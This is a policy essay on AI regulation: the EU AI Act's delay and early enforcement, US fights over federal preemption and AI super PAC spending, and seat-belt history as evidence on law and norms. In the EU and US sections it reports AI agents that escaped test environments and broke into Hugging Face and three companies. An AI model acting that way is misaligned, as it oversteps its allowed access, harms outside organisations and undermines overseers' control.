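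The delay in the standards explains why lawmakers moved the deadlines, but not why they narrowed the definition of a safety component or gave relief to larger firms. Some of the people responsible for the delay also stood to benefit from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. That doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose, and writing standards for a new technology takes time.

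Worry about competitiveness explains more of the Omnibus. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, counts about a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025, in areas including defence, chemicals and agriculture. AI companies cannot have caused all of these bills, so the AI Act would probably have come up for simplification without their lobbying. But business in general had demanded the simplification campaign, so the competitiveness explanation is partly about lobbying too. Many of the firms Stan describes still find the campaign too slow.

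The United States also applied pressure. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, and in April the US government urged the Commission to abandon the draft code of practice. President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. But the Omnibus is poor evidence that this pressure worked. Lawmakers left the rules for general-purpose models in place, although the leading American developers had most to gain from weakening them. US pressure may have made the Commission more willing to offer some concession, but the one it chose helped German machine makers at least as much as OpenAI.

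Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames the Act itself, arguing that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has only gained time. If she is right, companies had reasonable grounds to complain, and their success is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Her criticism also weakens the claim that industry got what it wanted, since most of the substantive duties will still apply after the delay. Because it concerns high-risk systems, it gives no reason to weaken the rules for frontier models.

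Lobbying probably had more effect on how far the Omnibus went than on whether the EU delayed the rules at all. Executives asked for a two-year delay and got sixteen months for high-risk uses and twelve for products. The standards were not ready that year, which gave the Commission a respectable reason to agree. Executives had no such reason for delaying the rules on frontier models, because the code of practice was ready, most leading developers had signed it, and the duties had already begun.

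The delay also shows that inertia, which usually protects existing laws, is weaker before the rules take effect. The high-risk rules had not yet started to apply when companies lobbied against them. Phasing in a law over several years gives its opponents time to lobby again before anyone has got used to complying.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require safer practices, and restrict or recall models. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls private "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies its first tool of choice. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.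 His firm represents model providers, so he is in a position to know, but a cooperative approach may please the companies more than it protects the public.

The office faced a serious case almost immediately. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo (2026), Commission officials said that both developers had informed them before the news became public. But Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. If the officials are right, the EU got early warning of the kind of event that the reporting duties cover.

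On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then be fined.

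Regnier, who had ruled out a pause the year before, told the companies in September to fix their problems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his warning that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

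By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Several advocacy groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the Parliament urged EU leaders in an open letter to support the stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

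That would take more staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The recommendation came from Pour Demain, which wants strong enforcement and was one of the groups behind the open letter. But in the Omnibus, lawmakers also told the Commission to give the office adequate money and permanent technical experts, so they saw the same need.

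### How the Act does on the four tests

In the AI Act, the EU adopted binding rules for frontier developers against the wishes of large American companies, European start-ups and three major governments.

The binding duties for frontier models survived all three rounds, though they cover fewer models than the Parliament had wanted. The high-risk duties also survived, but their delay can exempt some products for longer than the delay itself. If a product is lawfully on the market before the new deadline, its maker can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling CV-sorting software to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years by leaving the design alone. Under the old deadline, the same software would have had to comply from its first day on the market.

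Enforcement of the Act has begun. The AI Office will face a harder test if it finds a violation and has to decide whether to fine an American company while the US government threatens tariffs.

It is too early to judge whether the Act reduces harm. Developers had been subject to its duties for almost a year when their models attacked outside organisations. The duties did not prevent those attacks and may not have covered them. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape a test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the models were still in the laboratory, and the Commission could reply that breaking into a real company's systems counts as testing in real-world conditions.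 If the companies' argument prevailed, the Act would not cover some of the dangers from internal use that worry Apollo Research.

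## Has industry money kept the US Congress from regulating AI?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the development of frontier AI. But in 2025 it twice refused to ban state AI laws, which was what much of the industry most wanted from Washington. AI companies' executives and investors then spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, and in November their largest network lost the contest it had spent the most on. The absence of a federal law therefore doesn't show by itself that industry money prevented one.

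### The case for one national rule

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can generally stop states from regulating an industry even if it imposes few rules of its own. When it does write a rule, it can make it a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

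The industry's main argument against state AI laws is that they form a patchwork. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he found it very hard to imagine OpenAI complying with 50 different sets of rules. A developer usually releases the same model across the whole country, so it has to satisfy every state at once. The strictest state can end up setting the rule for the other 49, whose voters never elected its legislators. Even when state laws don't conflict, their requirements can add up. If 20 states each required their own audit, one model would go through 20 audits, which smaller developers would find hardest to afford. Supporters of preemption add that the patchwork slows American companies in their competition with China.

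This is a reasonable case for a single national rule, especially since a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would affect more than one state. But New York had copied most of California's text, so state laws on frontier AI still differed little at the end of 2025. The argument also supports a strict national rule as much as a lenient one, and the first proposals in Congress contained no national rule for frontier developers.

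| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New federal duties for frontier developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Clause in the budget bill | Ten-year ban, later a condition for subsidies | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Clause for the defence bill | Ban on most of them | None | Republican leaders dropped it |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits against states | None | Did not need Congress |
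| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year ban on rules for developing models | Yes | Sponsors rewrote the frontier provisions |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Yes, with outside audits | Went to committee |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Federal law would override them | Duty of care; government could block unsafe models | Not passed |
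| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act (outline) | Floor | Yes, with emergency powers | Full text still to come |

### Two defeats in 2025

The House of Representatives accepted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. Senate Republicans changed the ban so that only states that refrained from regulating AI could get certain federal subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that most Republican governors signed a letter against the ban. Parents whose children had died after online harms also campaigned against it. Some of the industry, including Anthropic, did too, according to Quartz.

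Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the effort in the Senate, tried to save the ban by offering Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise. The ban would last five years and exempt some laws, including one that protects Tennessee's musicians from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn agreed, then backed out and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

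The opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the ban after his compromise collapsed, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said that hours before the vote, the ban had looked like it might survive. Blackburn's support was unusually valuable because the Republican majority was so thin. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* records that the budget bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

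The second attempt never reached a vote. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) notes that the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal framework. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists pushed hard for it, and that the aim was to head off regulation in New York and California. Trump publicly called for preemption, but on 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

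These defeats are strong evidence against the idea that industry money controls Congress. The companies had money and the president's support, but their opponents included governors and state legislators from the president's party, who were defending their own powers. In Olson's terms, state officials are a compact group with a large stake. The companies also faced legislative inertia, because this time they were the ones asking for a change.

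On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unlawfully burden interstate trade. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

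### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for barring states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would have overridden a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft.

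Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting objections, narrowed the preemption, and introduced the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would restore much of what lawmakers in California and New York had cut. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside auditor. The auditor would see unredacted records, examine how the company uses its models internally and how it releases them, and report at least every six months. If the company redacted too much from the public version, a federal official could review the redactions.

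The bill would also treat the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. Breaking the audit rules would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A company that kept its auditor out for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

In exchange, states could not adopt or enforce any law that put "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The preemption clause has no three-year limit. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Because the clause also bars enforcement, it would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although states might argue that duties already in force are not "new".

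One weakness of this ceiling is that it covers more developers than the federal duties do. If a company trained a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power that the bill specifies, it would fall outside the federal duties, and the preemption clause would block states from making it publish a safety plan. Only Congress could close this gap, because the bill would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them.

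The sponsors defend the trade in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform rules to a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that could pass and that the president would sign. The advocacy group ARI considered the bill better than the June draft but objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

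By September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would override state laws and, in return, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

After the November elections, proposals in Congress became less favorable to the industry. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, stresses that it would let Utah set its own safeguards. Trahan's revisions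 to the FRONTIER Act, dated the same day, would also let states keep stronger laws.

### Two networks with opposite aims

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It typically buys advertisements for or against them. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in 2026, and each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

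Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the group's method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built a large fund, attacked candidates who favoured rules its donors disliked, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties.

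Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money doesn't go towards elections. The money may still increase election spending indirectly, because it can pay for research or advertising on policy and leave more of the nonprofit's other money for elections.

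Both sides depended on money from backers from competing AI developers, so it is misleading to treat "industry money" as a single force against regulation. Anthropic's critics could still say that it wants rules its rivals would find harder to meet.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The cryptocurrency industry spent about $170 million on the same elections. The $250 million figure in headlines combines the two.

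### The Bores primary

The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

Most of the money supported Bores. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against him. These sums total over $23 million, so the two counts probably cover different dates or kinds of spending. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

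Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but a single race is poor evidence that its money caused that result. Its side spent only a little over half as much as Public First. The advertisements against Bores may have been more effective than those for him, or Lasher may have been the stronger candidate anyway. Public First's money may even have hurt Bores, if voters disliked seeing an AI company's allies pay for his campaign.

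The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores may have changed very little about how the district's representative will vote. Leading the Future may have cared more about the defeat's effect on other politicians, who could see that the sponsor of a frontier AI law had lost.

### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who won. The figure is easy to inflate because most congressional seats are safe for one party. For example, a super PAC could spend $50,000 supporting each of 40 candidates who are certain to win, and $4 million supporting each of five in close races, four of whom lose. It could then advertise 41 wins in 45 races, a success rate of 91%, even though it spent nearly three-quarters of its money on candidates who lost and probably changed none of the 40 easy wins.

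Fairshake did something similar with cryptocurrency money. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

AI money was split similarly between safe and close seats, although the sums were smaller. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the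 closest races, as tallied by *Fortune*, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

These losses suggest that AI money did not decide many close races in November. It may still have helped, because the losing candidates might have done even worse without it. Some of the networks' Republican candidates may have lost because it was a bad year for their party, which also lost the Ohio Senate race, where the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million. To estimate the effect of the AI money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who received none.

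Spending on safe seats can also earn the gratitude of people who will be voting on AI bills, a benefit that election results don't measure. Because the spending doesn't change who wins these seats, Leading the Future's preference for them suggests that it wanted goodwill, a better win record to advertise, or both.

### Fear and public attention

Campaign money can influence legislators even when none of it is spent against them. A member of Congress who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a strict AI bill for fear that the network would spend against them too.

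The election results weaken that belief. White argues that much of the super PACs' power over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the losses have reduced this fear. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, and it faces a rival willing to outspend it to defend a candidate. In October, Altman himself said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

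Legislators' behaviour gives some support to this view. The FRONTIER Act, with its compulsory audits, came a month after Bores lost, and the SAFE AI Act outline two weeks after the general election. But the sponsors of those bills were the members least likely to be frightened, and a member who quietly decided against sponsoring one would not show up in any record. Other events may also have made the sponsors bolder, especially the summer's incidents of AI models breaking out of test environments, which both groups of sponsors mentioned.

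Public opinion gives legislators another reason to discount the threat. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 58% worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI than about it going too far. Such polls measure what people prefer but not how much they care. A voter can favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate because of rents or healthcare, so Congress can go years without acting despite majorities this large.

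The spending may have made some voters care more about AI regulation. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores, who told journalists that he forwarded its threats to his constituents. The money turned a state legislator's technical bill into a national story. Culpepper's theory implies that attracting such attention is a mistake for an industry. The networks seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since they cut their spending sharply after the primaries. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thinks the companies had underestimated how much people dislike AI.

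But public attention to AI was growing for other reasons too. Many people were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs, and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes were about local building projects, so they are little evidence of voters' views on audits of frontier models. The spending probably made AI regulation a more prominent issue in Bores's district, but there is no good evidence of how much it did so elsewhere.

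### Bills that never reach a vote

Money could also work by keeping bills off the agenda, and election results are almost no help in judging whether it does. A committee chair can leave a bill unscheduled without giving a reason or casting a vote. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September. A week later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections had essentially gone. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

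Lobbying may have contributed to the delay, but no public evidence shows that it kept a particular bill from a vote. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in late July of an election year, when Congress had little time left. Most bills also fail through inertia, regardless of who opposes them.

The dispute over preemption is another obstacle, and the industry's influence is easier to see there. Governors, state legislators and many safety groups won't support a federal bill that overrides state laws, while most AI companies have little reason to support one that doesn't. The White House has wanted preemption since 2025. Lessig's claim that corporations can stop almost anything only partly fits this deadlock, since state officials and their allies have been just as good at stopping what the companies wanted.

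The deadlock also has drawbacks for the companies. While Congress fails to act, they remain subject to California's law and soon to New York's, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill in 2026. Each new state law adds another set of rules, which makes a strict federal law that preempts state laws more attractive to companies that really want a single standard. Companies that mainly want to avoid rules would still do better to let such a bill die in committee.

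## Does law need education and social norms beside it?

People who say that regulation needs education and norms mean that the public must understand a danger and expect others to act on it, which is more demanding than approval in a poll. American car safety is a good test of this idea because, since the 1960s, governments have tried education without a law, a law that drivers hated, and laws backed by police and publicity. Researchers also counted seat belt use from the roadside, so the evidence doesn't rest only on what people claimed.

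### Ogburn's cultural lag

The idea that institutions lag behind technology goes back to the American sociologist William Ogburn. In *Social Change* (1922), he distinguished material culture, such as tools and factories, from the laws, customs and beliefs that people use to live with it. Material culture often changes first, and people suffer until the rest catches up. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories from about 1870, but courts kept applying old liability rules that often left injured workers with nothing. Most states replaced those rules with compensation schemes only after 1910.

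Critics object that Ogburn treated technology as developing on its own while society reacted to it. People decide which machines to build, and laws on patents and liability affect those decisions. Ogburn later accepted that technology need not be the first part of a culture to change.

Sometimes the law comes before the technology. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, point out that Britain passed a law on powered road vehicles in 1861, about twenty years before the first modern cars, because such vehicles shared the road with horses and pedestrians. They also note that governments met to regulate radio ten years after Marconi demonstrated it, because stations had to share a limited range of frequencies, whereas the US Congress took 34 years to regulate the telephone, which had no such limit. How long the law lags therefore depends partly on whether governments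 see a reason to act early.

### How laws and norms affect each other

Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), described four constraints on behaviour: law, norms, markets and architecture. He used "architecture" to mean the design of a place or device, which makes some actions easy and others impossible. In one of his examples, a government that wants people to wear seat belts can fine those who don't, fund a campaign to shame them, subsidise insurance discounts for those who do, or require cars that won't start until the driver buckles up. If the design is strict enough, norms may seem unnecessary.

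The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that a law can change norms and behaviour even when the police hardly enforce it, because people take it as a statement about what is acceptable. Many dog owners clean up after their pets, for example, although few expect a fine.

Richard McAdams (1997) offered an explanation based on people's desire for others' esteem. Suppose most passengers dislike riding with a driver who has been drinking, but each thinks the others don't mind, so nobody complains. If people take a new law as a sign that disapproval is widespread, a passenger can object without fear of looking fussy, and drivers learn that they will lose respect if they drink. This works only if the disapproval already exists, so it wouldn't work for a law that most people resent.

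For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and drink-driving, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more often, even after he accounted for their fear of getting caught. Fair treatment by police and courts strengthened that sense of legitimacy. But Tyler relied on self-reports, and people who respect the law may be less willing to admit breaking it.

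These theories suggest three separate ways in which norms could matter:

- **Compliance.** People may obey a rule because they agree with it or would be embarrassed to break it. This matters most when a rule binds millions of people whom officials can't watch. A rule on frontier AI development binds a few companies.
- **Political demand.** Voters who care about a danger may press legislators to adopt a rule, or defend it against repeal.
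- **Conduct where no rule reaches.** People may act safely even where no law requires it.

### Education without a law

From 1968, federal standards required seat belts in new cars, but no state required adults to wear them. Carmakers had argued beforehand, according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, that the public would not use belts, and at first the carmakers were right.

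The best early test of persuasion was a trial by Leon Robertson and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The institute's *Background Manual on the Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978) describes the method. The trial took place in a medium-sized city where the television system had two cables that could carry different advertisements. For nine months in 1971 and 1972, about 6,500 households on one cable saw professionally made commercials for seat belts, while a similar number on the other cable did not. In one commercial, a woman turned from her mirror to reveal a face scarred in a crash. The average viewer saw a commercial two or three times a week.

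Observers then recorded how many drivers from each group wore belts on the road and found no difference. Belt use stayed below 20% in both groups throughout the campaign.

This result suited the Institute because it favoured air bags, which work without persuasion. But other researchers found much the same. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, concluded from 22,000 observations of vehicles that radio and television announcements had little effect.

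The car companies ran their own campaigns in 1977 and reported better results. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, the share of drivers who told telephone interviewers that they usually wore belts rose from 29% to 41%. Robertson then observed traffic there and found only 13% of drivers wearing them. In Milwaukee, which had no campaign, 48% of drivers said they wore belts regularly, but only 12% were wearing them when observed. After a larger campaign around Detroit, the industry's observers reported that belt use had risen from 15% to 21%, but a government survey found 15% in Detroit both before and after.

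More personal messages may work better. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, ran a randomised trial with 218 young adults who did not always wear seat belts. After six weeks of text messages, 41% reported always wearing one, compared with 20% of the control group. But by 2022 nearly every state had a belt law and most people wore belts, so the messages supported an existing norm. The result also relies on self-reports, which were badly misleading in Milwaukee.

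Driver education is much more intensive than advertising, and the US government tested it in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) reviews the trial, which cost more than $4 million. Researchers randomly assigned 16,338 students to three groups. The first took an advanced course of over 70 hours, with simulators and night driving. The second took a short course that taught just enough to pass the driving test, and the third received no formal training.

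When researchers compared all the students they had assigned to a long driver education course, a short one or none, they found either no benefit from training or some harm, because trained students started driving earlier. The original report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983), found that both trained groups had fewer crashes in their first six months of licensed driving. But this comparison left out students who had not yet obtained a licence, and because the courses led students to get licences sooner, the licensed drivers in the three groups were no longer comparable. The short course also did at least as well as the long one.

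Later randomised trials in Australia, New Zealand and Sweden also found no overall reduction in crashes. The main exception that Williams and colleagues describe is Denmark, which introduced a new compulsory programme in 1986. Crashes fell by 35% among the drivers it affected and by 17% among older drivers, but the study was not randomised. The AAA Foundation compared 94,342 Oregon teenagers and found 4.3% fewer collisions among those who had taken driver education. That study was not randomised either, and careful teenagers may be more likely to take a course. But the DeKalb trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 15%, so it could have missed a benefit as small as Oregon's.

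In 1993 Louisiana began requiring 15-year-olds to take a 26-hour course before they could drive. Their crash rate fell by 11–20%, but only because about a third fewer of them got licences. Crashes per licensed 15-year-old went up. Nature's *Why the UK-led global AI summit is missing the point* (2023) offers road safety, including compulsory driver training, as a model for AI. The evidence for driver training is much weaker than the evidence for safer cars.

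### The car that wouldn't start

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, next tried to increase seat belt use through the design of the car. From August 1973 it required new cars without automatic protection to have an ignition interlock. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the engine would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches. The designers hoped to stop drivers from knotting the belt or fastening it behind them, as some had done to silence earlier warning systems.

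By some reports, belt use rose from a general rate of 12–15% to about 60% in cars with the interlock. The engineering rule had raised belt use where years of advertising had failed, without first changing drivers' attitudes. But furious drivers complained to Congress, and about a year after the rule took effect, Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks. It also limited compulsory warning buzzers to eight seconds and let owners disable the interlocks they already had.

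The device also had technical faults. The National Academies note that many drivers found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, and that the sensors were unreliable. A better device might have lasted longer. Even so, this one imposed a habit that six in seven people did not have, and it did so every time they wanted to drive.

Mother Jones (1977) blamed car lobbyists for the repeal and reported a claim by anonymous congressional staff that Ford had written the amendment, but public anger alone could explain the vote. The industry's influence is easier to see in the choice of the interlock. Carmakers disliked a plan to require air bags, and in 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon about safety rules in a meeting that the White House taped. The government then delayed the air-bag requirement and let companies fit interlocks instead. When Congress repealed the interlock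 rule, neither requirement remained. Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars* notes that the same law gave Congress 60 days to veto any future rule requiring air bags or similar devices.

The backlash did lasting harm, since the eight-second limit stayed in force until 2012. Ford voluntarily introduced a reminder that could last five minutes, and an early study found that it raised belt use by about five percentage points. NHTSA estimated that each point would save 250 lives a year, so the same gain nationwide would have saved about 1,250 a year.

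Motorcycle helmets followed a similar course. After Congress stopped pressing states to require them, 22 states had repealed their helmet laws by 1978.

### Why carmakers lobbied for belt laws

In the late 1970s the government returned to passive restraints (air bags and self-fastening belts). Carmakers argued instead for education and belt-use laws. Ford wanted a "vigorous educational campaign". General Motors doubted that states would pass belt laws yet, and proposed enough education to "effect a significant attitudinal change before enacting such a law".

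A company that wanted to avoid a rule on its own products claimed that norms must come first. The company may have been sincere, but following its advice would have meant a long wait, because campaigns had barely changed behaviour. The claim was also wrong about what the public disliked. In a 1977 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans opposed a $25 fine for not wearing a seat belt, but 46% supported compulsory air bags and 37% opposed them. Legislators had introduced seat belt bills in about 30 states, and none had passed.

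The carmakers had a rich opponent in the insurance industry. Companies that wrote more than 95% of American car insurance supported compulsory passive restraints, which would reduce the claims they had to pay. The Department of Transportation ordered passive restraints in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had not properly justified the cancellation.

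In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, then issued a rule that phased in passive restraints but allowed the government to drop the requirement if, by 1989, two-thirds of Americans lived in states with adequate belt laws. This gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for laws that would bind their customers instead of themselves. They funded Traffic Safety Now, which campaigned for belt laws in state capitals. New York passed the first such law in 1984, and many states soon followed.

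The states missed Dole's target, partly because some of their laws were too weak to count. The companies therefore ended up with both belt laws and passive restraints. Their lobbying had helped to pass the belt laws even though most voters had opposed such laws a few years earlier, so public demand was not necessary for the laws to pass.

### What the belt laws did

Observed seat belt use in the United States rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002. By then, every state except New Hampshire had a belt law for adults. The National Academies attribute this increase largely to laws combined with well-publicised enforcement. Belt use now exceeds 90%.

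Advertisers have claimed some of the credit for the rise in seat belt use. A campaign with two talking crash-test dummies began in 1985. AEF's *Seat Belt Education (1985-Present)* reports that belt use in 19 cities rose from 23% to 39% within about a year. But many state seat belt laws took effect in the same period, so we can't tell from these figures how much the campaign contributed.

A law without enforcement can fail to change behavior as completely as an advertisement can. Japan had a seat belt law in the 1970s that carried no penalty, and observers at expressway exits found fewer than 1% of people wearing belts. In Sydney, which also had a law, they found 83%.

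American states saw smaller differences of the same kind. Seat belt use typically jumped when a law took effect and then slipped. In Elmira, New York, three weeks of publicised police checks in October 1985 raised belt use from 49% to 77%, but four months later it had fallen to 66%. Publicity worked here because it warned drivers that they might get a ticket, which the 1971 commercials could not do. The review *Using media to impact health policy-making* also found better compliance with laws where media campaigns ran, but the campaigns always ran alongside other measures, such as police enforcement of belt use in Nevada.

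Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared changes in seat belt use and traffic deaths across all US jurisdictions. They estimated that a seat belt law raised use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if police needed another reason to stop the car. Greater use reduced deaths, but by significantly less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no clear sign that belted drivers took more risks.

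One likely reason for the smaller effect is that careful drivers comply first. Suppose 20 of 100 unbelted drivers are so reckless that they account for half the deaths that belts could help prevent. If a law persuades 50 of the other 80 to buckle up, belt use rises by 50 percentage points, but the new users account for less than a third of those deaths. A rule can therefore achieve high compliance without reducing harm as much.

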